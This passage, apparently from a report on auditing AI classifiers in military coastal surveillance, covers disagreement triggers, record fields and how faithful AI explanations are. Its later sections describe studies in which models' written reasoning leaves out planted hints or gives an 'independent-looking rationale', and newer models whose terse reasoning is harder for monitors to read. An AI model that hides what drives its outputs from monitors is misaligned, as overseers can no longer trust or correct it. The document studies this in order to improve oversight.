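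A small difference in ratings can change the action, so distance alone is not enough to decide when to open a record. Suppose the command's standing orders call for an armed intercept when the probability of an attack craft is 0.60 or more, a camera drone inspection when it is between 0.10 and 0.60, and no action when it is below 0.10. The table adds two more invented contacts. On contact B, the system's ratings are 0.62, 0.33 and 0.05, and the operator's are 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05. On contact C, the system's are 0.02, 0.90 and 0.08, and the operator's are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.88.

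| Contact | Distance | Action on the system's rating | Action on the operator's rating | Distance above 0.30? | Different action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the example above) | 0.55 | Armed intercept | Drone | Yes | Yes |
| B | 0.07 | Armed intercept | Drone | No | Yes |
| C | 0.80 | None | None | Yes | No |

On contact B, the system and the operator almost agree, but one rating leads to sending armed sailors and the other to sending a camera. A trigger based on the distance between ratings would miss this disagreement, so the command needs a second trigger that opens a record whenever the two ratings lead to different actions. The ambulance dispute also needs this second trigger. The system and the dispatcher agree completely about the patient, so the distance between their interpretations is zero, and a record will open only if the command compares the actions each favours.

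Contact C has the largest distance of the three but matters least, because nobody will act on it either way. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) found a similar weakness in a rule that sent a human to the aspects of a case where the human and the AI would probably disagree most. The rule didn't consider whether settling the disagreement would help predict the outcome. Rules that took this into account did consistently better.

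The action trigger should therefore take priority, but the distance trigger is still worth having. Standing orders can set their cut-offs in the wrong place, and the command may find this out only from disagreements that seemed harmless at the time. Contact C might also interest the software's developers. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, in which developers look across many cases and retrain or redesign the system. Developers should handle a classifier that repeatedly mistakes yachts for fishing boats, and a short entry with both ratings is enough for them.

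Both triggers also open a record when the operator disagrees with the system but defers to it. If the operator on contact A defers and orders the armed intercept, the action matches the system's recommendation, but the operator's rating still differs from the system's by 0.55 and still points to the drone.

### What a lower threshold costs

Both triggers need the operator's rating, and nobody can rate every contact on a busy night. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) suggests that asking for a rating only when the system reports that it is unsure would work badly. It compared the uncertainty of image classifiers with the disagreement among people who had labelled the same pictures, and found only weak to moderate correlations, between 0.24 and 0.55. Relying on the system's uncertainty would also miss cases in which the system is confidently wrong, which are often the most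 dangerous.

The possible consequences of an action are a better guide. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) assigns actions to three levels of human review according to their type, severity and reversibility, and the system's confidence. It also logs the reason for each assignment. A coastal command could similarly require a rating before any armed intercept and leave it optional for a drone flight. If the command logged its reasons, a reviewer could see why it asked for a rating on one contact and not on another.

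The threshold then determines how many ratings require records. In another invented example, operators rate 100 contacts in a twelve-hour watch, and each record takes three minutes to complete. If five contacts exceed a distance of 0.30, record-keeping takes 15 minutes. If lowering the threshold to 0.10 raises the number to 40, it takes two hours that the operators would otherwise spend watching the sea.

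A low threshold also catches differences that have little to do with the machine. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) used total variation distance to compare how language models and people had labelled political speeches. With detailed labels, the average distance between two groups of people was 0.45, almost as large as the 0.49 between people and a combination of models. With broader labels, the figures were 0.19 and 0.32. Political speeches differ greatly from radar contacts, but the figures show that a threshold of 0.30 can be sensible with a few broad categories and far too low with many narrow ones. A command can have two experienced operators rate the same contacts independently, then set its threshold above the usual distance between their ratings.

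Operators may also adjust their ratings to avoid the paperwork. On contact A, an operator who believes the probability of an attack craft is 0.15 could enter 0.45, with 0.50 for a fishing boat. The distance would fall to 0.25, which is too small for the distance trigger to open a record. The action trigger would still catch contact A, but not every contact has an action cut-off in the right place. Fear of blame adds to the temptation. In interviews for *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support for medical emergencies, participants worried about the legal consequences of disagreeing with a recommendation, especially if the disagreement was kept in the patient's record. It probably helps if the software opens the record automatically, because then the operator doesn't seem to be making an accusation.

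Some of the time saved by a higher threshold should go towards checking agreements. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking for a documented reason for agreement as well as disagreement, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. Operators could manage a short reason for perhaps one agreement in fifty. The software should choose the sample at random, because operators would tend to pick cases they had studied carefully.

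*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) predicts that adding more log entries will improve oversight less and less unless the entries have defined types and links to each other. The paper does not measure this effect, but al-Qaim makes the prediction plausible. Investigators had no link from the strike to Maven's log, so more entries in the log would not have helped them.

### The fields and the reason for each

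Every disagreement record should have the same fields. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) makes this one of the main differences between an audit record and a log, because uniform records are easy to search and compare, and because the reader may be an outsider who arrives long afterwards with only partial access to the system. An empty field will puzzle such a reader, so operators and software should write "none received" or "not known" where that is the answer.

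The record first needs its own number, the number of the contact and the numbers of the log entries it draws on, so that a reviewer can get from one to another. Driouich and colleagues treat a broken link between a log entry and its input or output as a defect, just like a missing field. If the operating organisation and its supplier hold separate logs, both should use the same contact number.

The software should record separately when it produced its interpretation, when the interpretation appeared on the operator's screen, when the operator gave a rating and when somebody decided what to do. All four times should come from the same clock, because a thirty-second difference between clocks could make it look as if an operator had ignored a warning that had not yet arrived.

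The record should list each input source, the age of its data and anything that was missing. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), a design for the Brazilian armed forces, would show operators the chain of evidence behind each threat estimate, drawn from sources such as radar detections, intercepted signals and intelligence reports. The record should include the same chain. Solozobov includes the age of the stalest input and the share of expected inputs that arrived. A separate age for each input is more useful in a disagreement, because the system may have relied on old data while the operator looked at new data.

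The model version identifies the software that produced the interpretation, and the configuration version identifies the settings in use, such as alert thresholds, display filters and local rules. Either can change without the operator noticing. A reviewer who knows only the model version might blame the classifier for an alert that a changed threshold caused.

The software should store every alternative with its confidence, in ranked order. If the record for contact A said only "attack craft, 0.70", nobody could calculate the distance, and a reviewer would not know whether the system had assigned a fishing boat a substantial probability or almost none. The ranking shows how the system rated the alternatives but not why. Solozobov accepts that neural networks do not keep a list of the rules they applied, and any reasons a system states may not reflect what produced its output.

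The record also needs a screenshot of the operator's screen, or enough data to redraw it, including which tabs were open and which warnings were visible. This can't establish what the operator noticed, but it establishes what they could have seen and so rules out some unfair criticism. If a warning was behind a closed tab, nobody should blame the operator for missing it without also asking why it was hidden there.

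The record should include the operator's ratings in the same categories the system uses, the time of the rating and the operator's main reason. It should also state whether the operator had already seen the system's rating, since a person who has seen 0.70 may move their own rating towards it. The operator may also know things that no sensor recorded, such as the habits of local crews, and the operator's assessment is the only place where that knowledge will appear.

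The action field should contain the recommendation, the other options considered and the action taken. It must also show who had the authority to take that action. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, distinguish authentication, which identifies an actor, from authority, which defines what the actor may do. A login can show that the operator was at the console, but not that the operator had the authority to call off an intercept. If the commander decides, the record should state whether and when the operator's doubts reached the commander.

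The time an operator had to decide is easy to leave out of a disagreement record. Solozobov's schema, for example, records how long a person took to override the system but not how long the person had. Taking forty seconds is quick if the operator had twenty minutes, but dangerously slow if the operator had only forty-five seconds.

Finally, the record needs a field for the outcome, which is usually empty at first. The schema requires later information to go into a new record that refers to the original, so that nobody edits what the operator wrote at the time. The outcome entry should state who established the outcome and how, and it must allow "never established" as an answer.

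### The completed record

This is how the record for contact A might look. Every detail is invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifiers | Record 0093; contact A; operator's console 4 |
| Kind and trigger | Identity; distance of 0.55 and different actions |
| Times | System's interpretation 05:41:10; on screen 05:41:12; operator's rating 05:41:50; doubt reported to commander 05:42:20; decision 05:43:05 |
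| Inputs and their age | Radar track, 3 seconds; thermal camera still, 110 seconds; no identification broadcast received |
| Versions | Classifier 4.2; configuration "harbour, night", intercept cut-off 0.60 |
| Ranked alternatives | Attack craft 0.70; fishing boat 0.25; other 0.05 |
| On the screen | Track, "attack craft 0.70" and "recommend armed intercept"; alternatives behind a closed tab; age of the still not shown |
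| Operator's assessment | Attack craft 0.15; fishing boat 0.80; other 0.05; given after seeing the system's rating. "Live camera shows nets on deck. Boats hurry back for the market at this hour." |
| Action and authority | Recommended: armed intercept. Also considered: radio call, camera drone. Taken: drone, with the intercept crew on standby. Decided by the watch commander |
| Time available | About 20 minutes until the contact could reach the harbour, 6 nautical miles away at 18 knots |
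| Outcome | Not yet known. Linked entry at 06:20: fishing boat, identified from drone footage at 05:52 |

According to the record, the classifier had used an image almost two minutes old, while the operator was watching a live picture with the nets in view. They may have disagreed because they had different evidence, so the fix may be a faster camera feed rather than a better classifier. The operator had no way of knowing the classifier's image was old, because the screen did not show its age.

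The outcome supports the operator, but it does not prove the system's rating was unreasonable. If the system is well calibrated, three in ten contacts it rates at 0.70 will not be attack craft. The record also helps explain later why the commander did not send the intercept at once. Looking first was reasonable with twenty minutes available, but would have been much riskier with four.

### What recorders and provenance standards offer

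Aviation and shipping have long kept recordings for investigators to use after an incident. Airliners carry one recorder for instrument readings and control positions, and another for cockpit sound. Large ships carry voyage data recorders. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, updated the requirements for these in *Adoption of Revised Performance Standards for Shipborne Voyage Data Recorders (VDRs)* (2012).

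According to Maritime Professional's *Revised VDR Standards Commence July 2014*, a ship's voyage data recorder must record sound from the bridge, the displays of both main radars, the electronic chart display, the status of mandatory alarms, position broadcasts from ships, and engine orders and the engine's responses. Two of these requirements are useful for recording disagreements. Recording the radar display preserves what the officers saw, which can differ from the raw data. Pairing each engine order with its response lets an investigator tell a bad order from a good one that the engine did not carry out. A disagreement record pairs the recommendation with the action for a similar reason.

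A ship's recorder must also store its own configuration data, and IEC (2013), the matching technical standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, added requirements for this. Settings change more often in command software than in a ship's recorder, so the case for recording them is stronger in command software.

The main advantage of recorders over a disagreement record is that they run continuously, so they do not depend on a trigger that might fail to fire. A basic log of everything has the same advantage. But recorders capture a person's thoughts only if the person speaks. If an officer distrusts the radar but says nothing, the bridge audio will not show it, and an operator working alone at a console has nobody to talk to. Recorders suit a single vehicle because investigators know from its loss or damage which hours to examine. Staff at a surveillance station may discover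 months later that one contact among thousands was important, so they need an index to find it.

The World Wide Web Consortium's PROV standard is a better model for the inputs. It describes the origin of data as a network of entities, activities and agents. For contact A, the camera still is an entity, the classification is an activity that used it, and the label "attack craft" is another entity, which the classification generated. The software and the operator are agents. A reviewer could follow these links from the label back to the old image.

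PROV is a good format for part of the record, but it is less useful for recording the human side of a disagreement. Solozobov notes that it has no record of human overrides and no indicators of how good a decision was, and cites earlier research that found it has no specific way to describe motives for a course of action. A command could enter the system's rating and the operator's rating as two entities, but it would have to add its own fields to show that they conflict and how the conflict ended.

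### A test of decision records against logs

Some evidence suggests that auditors can answer questions from a structured record that they cannot answer from a log. Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, proposes a "decision artifact", a lasting record of how software turned a goal into a plan, including the options it rejected and the reasons. Chernov compared it with the log of an admission controller, a program that accepts or rejects proposed changes to a computer cluster one at a time. Of six questions an auditor might ask, all six could be answered from the artifact alone, and two from the log alone. The last column applies the same questions to the coastal record.

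| Auditor's question | Decision artifact | Admission log | Record for contact A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the request admitted? | Yes | Yes | Yes: the commander rejected the recommendation |
| Which capability served it? | Yes | No | Yes: the drone |
| What else was considered? | Yes | No | Yes: the intercept and the radio call |
| Why was each alternative rejected? | Yes | Yes | Partly: the operator's reason for doubting the attack label, but nothing on the radio call |
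| Was a compliant alternative available? | Yes | No | Yes, if standing orders permitted the other options |
| Can the decision be re-derived and checked? | Yes | No | Not the human part |

The last question produced the strongest result. Using only the artifact, Chernov compared the highest-ranked option that had passed the policy checks with the option the software had chosen. They matched in all ten decisions. Nobody can rerun a commander's decision, so no record of contact A could support the same check.

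The six-to-two score is limited evidence because much of the gap reflects what the two programs do rather than how well they keep records. An admission controller receives only one proposal at a time, so it cannot report alternatives that nobody offered it, as Chernov acknowledges. The test was also small, used policies for software with no human operator, and came from a single researcher who designed both the artifact and the questions.

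The prototype's artifact also recorded none of the conditions at the time of the decision, although Chernov's own definition calls for them, and a reader could still answer all six questions from it. An operations room needs questions that can't be answered from a record without that context. For contact A, the missing context would have included the age of the camera image, which is the best clue to why the system and the operator disagreed.

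According to *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), many logs hold enough data to replay a decision but not enough to judge whether the process was appropriate, for example whether the right data was available and whether the model was fit for its purpose. A command testing its own records should add such questions to Chernov's six, along with one about what the operator believed before acting.

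## Recording the system's reasons

The record for contact A contains the system's ratings but no reason for them. A reviewer may suspect that the old camera image produced the 0.70 for "attack craft", but the boat's speed or the missing identification broadcast could equally have done so. To find out the cause, the command has to record more of what went into the rating, or at least enough to test an explanation later.

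A command can record five kinds of evidence, listed here roughly from most to least direct: the inputs, the scores, feature attributions (estimates of how much each input contributed), written reasoning, and readings of the network's internal state. The inputs are facts about the event, but a written reason is a claim about it and may be false. A reason is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the output, and plausible to the degree that it convinces a reader. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes this distinction from a 2020 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg. An operator at a console can usually judge only whether a reason is plausible.

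### Inputs and scores

The software should save the inputs exactly as the model received them. For an image classifier, that means the cropped and resized picture, because details in the camera's frame, such as nets on a ship's deck, may be outside the crop. For a language model, it means the whole prompt, including the standing instructions, the operator's messages, each retrieved passage and the results from other programs. The software should save the text of retrieved passages rather than just links, since somebody may later edit the documents.

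*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) proposes a format for recording a system's reasons. Each time the software fetches evidence, it records the data, the sources it queried, its search plan and its confidence. When it investigates a question, it also records which hypotheses it tested and which evidence was missing. The list of queried sources is more reliable than any field a language model fills in, because software can compile it mechanically.

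A record of the system's inputs shows what information was available to it, but not which information it used. If a retrieved intelligence report mentions smugglers, listing it as a "source" suggests that it influenced the rating, though it may have had no effect.

Scores come from the last step of the calculation. A typical classifier gives each category a raw score $z_i$ and converts the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

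$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the raw scores for contact A were 2.64 for an attack craft, 1.61 for a fishing boat and 0 for anything else. With $T = 1$, the formula gives the 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 in the record. With $T = 2$, the same raw scores give 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14. The ranking is unchanged, but 0.54 is below the command's cut-off of 0.60 for an armed intercept, so the system would have recommended the drone. If the record includes the raw scores and the temperature, a reviewer can tell a change in the classifier from a change in the temperature.

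The probabilities also have to add up to 1 across the system's categories. If "other" is a poor fit for an overloaded dinghy, most of the probability will go to attack craft and fishing boats, and the output may look confident about an object the system was not trained to recognise.

A language model can also output a confidence figure, but "90 per cent sure" may just be more generated text. Seck's design replaces this single number with several signals, some of which the surrounding software computes. The record should show whether the model generated each number or the software computed it.

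### Feature attributions

A feature attribution divides the credit for an output among the inputs. For images it is usually a heat map, brightest over the pixels that did most to raise the classifier's score. Some methods calculate how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Others fit a simple model to the classifier's behaviour on inputs close to the original. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives two widely used tools, LIME and SHAP, as examples of the second approach.

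SHAP is based on the Shapley value from game theory, which is the average amount an input adds over every order in which the inputs could be added. Suppose the classifier rates contact A at 0.10 for "attack craft" when it has neither the speed nor the image, 0.30 with the speed alone, 0.40 with the image alone, and 0.70 with both. The speed adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, an average of 0.25. The image adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second, an average of 0.35. The two averages add up to 0.60, the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.70.

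The weak point is the phrase "neither the speed nor the image". A classifier that always receives a speed can't represent a missing one, so the attribution tool has to substitute a value, such as the average speed of past contacts. Eighteen knots is fast compared with a loaded tanker but may be ordinary for a small boat, so the attribution depends on the comparison and is almost impossible to interpret if saved without it.

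Attributions also show which parts of an image the classifier relied on, but not how it interpreted them. A bright patch over the deck of contact A would look the same whether the classifier had treated the nets as fishing gear or as a cover for a mounted gun.

Some heat maps do not depend on what the model has learned. Researchers test for this by replacing the model's learned weights with random numbers and producing the map again. If the map hardly changes, it cannot be explaining the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* cites Adebayo and colleagues (2018) for this test, and a command could require any attribution tool to pass it before purchase.

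An operator can also ask a language model which parts of its input mattered most. The model writes an answer that looks like an attribution, without calculating one. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) tested such answers and found that their faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the dataset. The models it tested are old, but a record should still label calculated attributions and written ones differently.

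### Written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each word becomes part of the input for the next, so the text can be part of the calculation, and it is often the richest evidence available of the system's reasons. OpenAI reports in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* that monitoring the chain of thought for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

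In an operations room, a language model might write a short justification for a label or a recommended target. If a separate classifier produced the label, the language model is explaining a calculation it did not perform. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations written by different models, even stronger ones. They tested only language models, not radar or image classifiers, but the result is a reason to be wary of a justification written by a separate program. The record should name the program that wrote each reason.

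Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which reasoning text can be unfaithful:

- The model has in effect settled on its answer, and the text justifies it afterwards.
- The model needs the extra calculation that writing the text allows, but the words do not reflect that calculation.
- The wording carries information that a human reader cannot see.

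No single test detects all three. Researchers test for the first by changing something that influences the answer and checking whether the text mentions it. They test for the second by damaging or removing the text and checking whether performance drops. They test for the third by paraphrasing the text, since a drop in performance would mean the exact wording carried information.

### What the planted hints showed

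The best-known figures on how often a model's reasoning text discloses what influenced its answer come from experiments that Anthropic published in 2025. Its researchers gave two models multiple-choice questions, then gave them the same questions with a hint pointing to a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning text mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's text did so in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent. In the other cases, the text left out the decisive influence. Those texts were longer on average than the ones that mentioned the hint, so greater length did not indicate a more faithful account in these experiments.

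Young then ran a similar test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Young used another language model to classify the reasoning text, which acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for the worst model to 89.9 per cent for the best. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge the hint more often.

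These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. A second method, which searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to a panel of three models, gave 82.6 per cent on the same cases. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3 and 98.9 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test, almost twice Anthropic's figure, probably because Young's hints were more explicit and the standard for acknowledgement was looser, and perhaps because the model had been updated. Buyers can therefore learn very little from a supplier's claim of "90 per cent faithful" unless the supplier also publishes the test.

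The differences between hints are more useful to a command. When a hint supposedly came from unauthorised access to the answer key, the model mentioned it in its reasoning 79.4 per cent of the time. The rate was 53.9 per cent when a Stanford professor supposedly favoured the answer, and 35.5 per cent when the model had supposedly given that answer before. Operators routinely supply hints of the last two kinds. If an operator types "looks like a fishing boat to me" and then asks a language model to assess the contact, the model may agree because of that remark but cite the hull shape as its reason. The audit trail would then appear to show two independent interpretations when there was only one.

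Commands should record whether the system had received the operator's view before it gave its own, just as they record whether the operator had seen the system's rating. Better still, the software could keep the operator's view out of the prompt until the system has given its first interpretation.

Young also compared the reasoning text with the final answer shown to the user. In a rougher keyword search, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned it in 93 per cent of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. An archive that kept only the answers would have lost about two-thirds of these mentions across the 12 models.

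### Whether an omission is unfaithful

Hint tests count a model's written reasoning as unfaithful if it omits the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that this is too strict, because a network's calculation is spread over a huge number of operations and any readable account has to leave things out. On this view, reasoning that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false.

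Zaman and Srivastava's evidence depends on separating two questions, as *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) also does. The first is whether the explanation reflects what influenced the answer, which researchers can test by planting a hint. The second is whether the answer depended on the written text. Zaman and Srivastava tested the second by replacing reasoning texts that had failed the hint test with three dots. This changed more than 20 per cent of the answers in many of their settings, and 60 per cent in one. The text had contributed to those answers even though it did not mention the hint.

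They also generated many answers to each question. When the hint came from a professor, one small model had a chance of close to 90 per cent of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was hidden in the question's formatting. They take this as a sign that some omissions result from the model condensing its explanation and others do not.

The distinction between unfaithful and incomplete reasoning text is important for research on how language models work. It helps an operator much less, because an operator sees one text, not 16. If that text leaves out the decisive influence, it will mislead the operator about this contact whether it is unfaithful or merely incomplete. But the argument does change how a reviewer should treat the record. If the reasoning text doesn't mention a factor, that isn't evidence that the factor played no part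 or that the system was deceitful.

Mayne and colleagues avoid the question of omissions by asking whether an explanation helps somebody predict what the model will do next. They gave a second model a question and the first model's answer, and asked it to predict the first model's answer to a slightly different question, with and without the first model's explanation. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

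$$NSG = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If predictions were right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the score would be 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 per cent. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the actual scores ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, so the explanations were informative. But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the answer wrong after reading them.

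This measure is close to what an operator needs. An operator who reads "fast approach, no broadcast" forms an expectation of how the system will treat the next fast, silent boat, and relies on the system accordingly. In that study, explanations from the better models helped on average but badly misled about one time in 15. Such explanations are worth showing to operators, but they are a poor basis for a finding about a particular strike.

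### Newer models write less down

Reasoning text may become less informative as models improve. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a second model, the monitor, saw only Astra's reasoning, only its actions and final output, or everything, and then answered questions about what Astra had done. Monitors that saw only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol for most lengths of text.

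According to OpenAI, the main cause was Astra's shorter reasoning, which often omitted or weakened the evidence the monitor needed and was more often empty or nearly empty. Most of the gap closed when Astra wrote at length, except in two test settings, one of them a set of health questions involving a patient's opinion. There the researchers' change to the input shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". This resembles the case of the operator's remark about the fishing boat.

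On the same health questions, Astra's final answers cited the added information more often than its predecessor's did. By contrast, the models Young tested mostly mentioned the hint in their reasoning but not in their answers. A command can't know in advance whether the reasoning or the answer will reveal more about what influenced the system, so it should keep both.

OpenAI also reports that Astra, though harder to monitor than its predecessor, is less likely to violate safety restrictions. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about monitoring its most powerful models, and that Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than past models, though its reasoning remains legible and informative.

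A model can also do more of its calculation without writing anything. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that pass information through the same layers several times before producing the next word. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses such a design, and that several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until reasoning became completely opaque. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design.

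In practice, a command's audit trail is at risk when the model is upgraded. The trail may depend on the older model writing out its reasoning in full, and the next version may give better answers with only two lines of explanation. Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer publishes a full set of measures of how readable, faithful and useful its models' reasoning is, though each measure has been published by at least one. A buyer can ask for those figures for each version and treat a sharp fall as a reason to delay the upgrade or to strengthen the other parts of the record first.

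### Save the reason when the output appears

Seck holds that an explanation must record the reasoning as it occurred, not summarize it afterwards. If an investigator asks a language model in March why it flagged a boat in January, the model generates a new text from the new prompt instead of looking up a memory of January.

An explanation generated later can differ from the original for several reasons. The supplier may have updated the model. The prompt may now contain the outcome, in which case the model is explaining a known mistake. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that both answers and explanations can vary between runs even with an identical model and prompt. The new explanation may still be useful to an investigator as a hypothesis, but the record should store it as a separate entry, with its own time, model version and prompt.

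Asking a model for a reason can affect its answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites studies in which asking a model to explain itself made its predictions less accurate. A command that adds "and give your reasons" to a working prompt has changed the system and should test it again. The record should also show whether the model wrote its reason before or after the answer, because only a reason written first could have contributed to the answer.

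The saved text also records part of the information the operator had when deciding. If the screen showed "fast approach, no broadcast", that text could explain why the operator deferred even if it was completely wrong about the classifier. This is another reason to keep a copy of the operator's screen in the record.

### Testing a stated reason

Reviewers can test a saved reason by changing the input it mentions. Suppose the screen for contact A had shown "Attack craft: fast approach to harbour, no identification broadcast." The reviewers load the saved inputs into the same version of the system and first need to confirm that an unchanged rerun gives the original rating of 0.70. They then change one input, run the system again and compare the ratings. All the results below are invented.

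| Change to the inputs | Rating for "attack craft" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| Speed reduced from 18 knots to 8 | 0.68 |
| Broadcast from a registered fishing boat added | 0.66 |
| 110-second-old camera still replaced with a current one | 0.22 |

The two stated reasons barely affected the rating, but the image, which the screen did not mention, changed it completely. A reviewer who trusted the stated reasons might have retrained the classifier to give less weight to a boat's speed, when the problem was a slow camera feed.

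However, changing one factor at a time can make a correct reason look wrong. If the classifier treats either high speed or radio silence as suspicious enough on its own, changing only one would hardly move the rating. If changing both brought it down to 0.35, the stated reason would have been largely right. Mayne and colleagues criticise earlier tests for varying a single concept at a time, and their own pairs of questions could differ in up to two features.

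The changed input must also be realistic. If the reviewers edit the speed to 8 knots but leave the radar positions as far apart as before, the input describes a boat that cannot exist, and the system's response to it means little. Mayne and colleagues took their comparisons from real data for this reason. A command could do the same by searching its archive for contacts that resembled contact A except in speed.

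If the system's ratings vary by a few hundredths between identical runs, reviewers should treat 0.70 and 0.68 as the same result. They should run the unchanged input perhaps ten times to see how much the rating varies, then run each changed version repeatedly as well.

Some systems can state a reason in a form that is easier to test. An operator could ask what would have to be different for the system to call contact A a fishing boat. If the answer is "a speed below 10 knots", a single rerun at 9 knots will show whether it is true. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines such statements in ten language models and sets the same condition, counting a statement as faithful only if making the stated change changes the model's decision.

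*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses a different check, which edits the explanation and keeps the question the same. The model first answers the question given its own explanation. It then rewrites the explanation to support another answer, and a new session answers the question given the rewritten version. If the answer changes as intended, the original explanation counts as faithful. But a model whose answers always follow the explanation it is given would pass every time. The check shows that the explanation can steer the answer, not that it describes what produced the original answer, so changing the inputs is the better test for a disputed contact.

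Both tests are meant for the days after a decision, not for the moment when there are 20 minutes to decide. They work only if the command has saved the inputs.

### Readings of the network's internal state

As a network processes an input, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. The network computes its output from these numbers. They come last here because nobody can interpret them without another tool, and that tool can be wrong.

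The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. Engineers might show the network thousands of pictures of armed and unarmed boats, save the activations, and train the probe to tell the two apart. They could then run the probe on the activations from contact A and find that the network's internal state looked like its state for armed boats. Other tools break the activations down into thousands of recurring patterns, called features, and researchers name each feature by looking at the inputs that trigger it. The newest tools translate activations directly into sentences.

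Reading a model's activations can reveal what its written reasoning leaves out. Zaman and Srivastava decoded the layers of their models into words and traced hint-related ideas that never appeared in the written reasoning. OpenAI mentions activation monitoring as a possible alternative to monitoring the reasoning text.

A probe that finds "armed" in the activations shows only that the information was there, and the classifier may not have used it. The probe may also have learned something else that armed boats have in common, such as grey paint. The name of a feature is a researcher's guess from examples. A reading written as a sentence is the most convincing, so it is the easiest to believe without checking. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a reading deserves credit only in proportion to the correct predictions it makes about how the model would behave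 if something changed. Written reasons have to pass the same test. If, according to a reading, the network detected a weapon on the deck, covering that part of the image should lower the rating.

A command might be tempted to store the activations themselves and leave the interpretation to future experts. Consider a language model with 80 layers, each of which produces 8,192 values for every token (a word or part of a word), with each value taking up 2 bytes:

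$$80 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 = 1{,}310{,}720 \text{ bytes} \approx 1.3 \text{ MB per token}$$

The activations for a prompt and answer of 2,000 tokens, about three pages of text, would take about 2.6 GB to store. The text alone takes roughly 8 kilobytes, so the activations are some 330,000 times larger. On the earlier assumption of 100 contacts in a twelve-hour watch, they would fill about 260 GB a watch and 190 terabytes a year. These figures include only one list of values per layer, and the network calculates many more.

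Storing activations only for the five disagreements in each watch would reduce the total to less than 10 terabytes a year, which many organisations could afford. A stronger objection than cost is that the activations add little to the records the command should keep in any case. They are meaningless without the exact version of the model that produced them. If the command has that version and the full text, engineers can recalculate the activations, to the extent that a rerun reproduces the original. A command that rents its model over a network connection will probably never receive the activations.

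Commands should spend the effort on these items instead:

- the inputs as the model received them, including retrieved passages and the operator's messages
- the raw scores, all the alternatives and the settings that turned scores into a recommendation
- the full reasoning text, the final answer and the words that appeared on the screen, each with the name and version of the program that wrote it
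- any attribution or probe reading that somebody saw at the time, with the version of the tool and the comparison it used

A command may have to negotiate for access to the system's reasoning text. Davies and Bearman note that developers can have reasons to withhold it, since competitors could use it to train their own models and it sometimes contains dangerous information. They recommend giving qualified third parties access under agreed terms. A command should settle the terms of access before it signs the contract, and check that it will receive the original text and not a summary.

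### Whether a record needs explanations at all

Because stated reasons are often misleading, a command could choose not to record them. It would keep the inputs, test the system thoroughly and judge it on its results.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes a legal framework that favours this approach, although for American civilian agencies. Each AI system would have a dossier on its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. Under what Caputo calls "deference to audit", courts would check whether the agency had audited the system against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. One evaluation could support many decisions, so the work of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of decisions. For contact A, a finding that the classifier mislabels one in eight wooden fishing boats at dawn would be more informative than any sentence the classifier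 could display.

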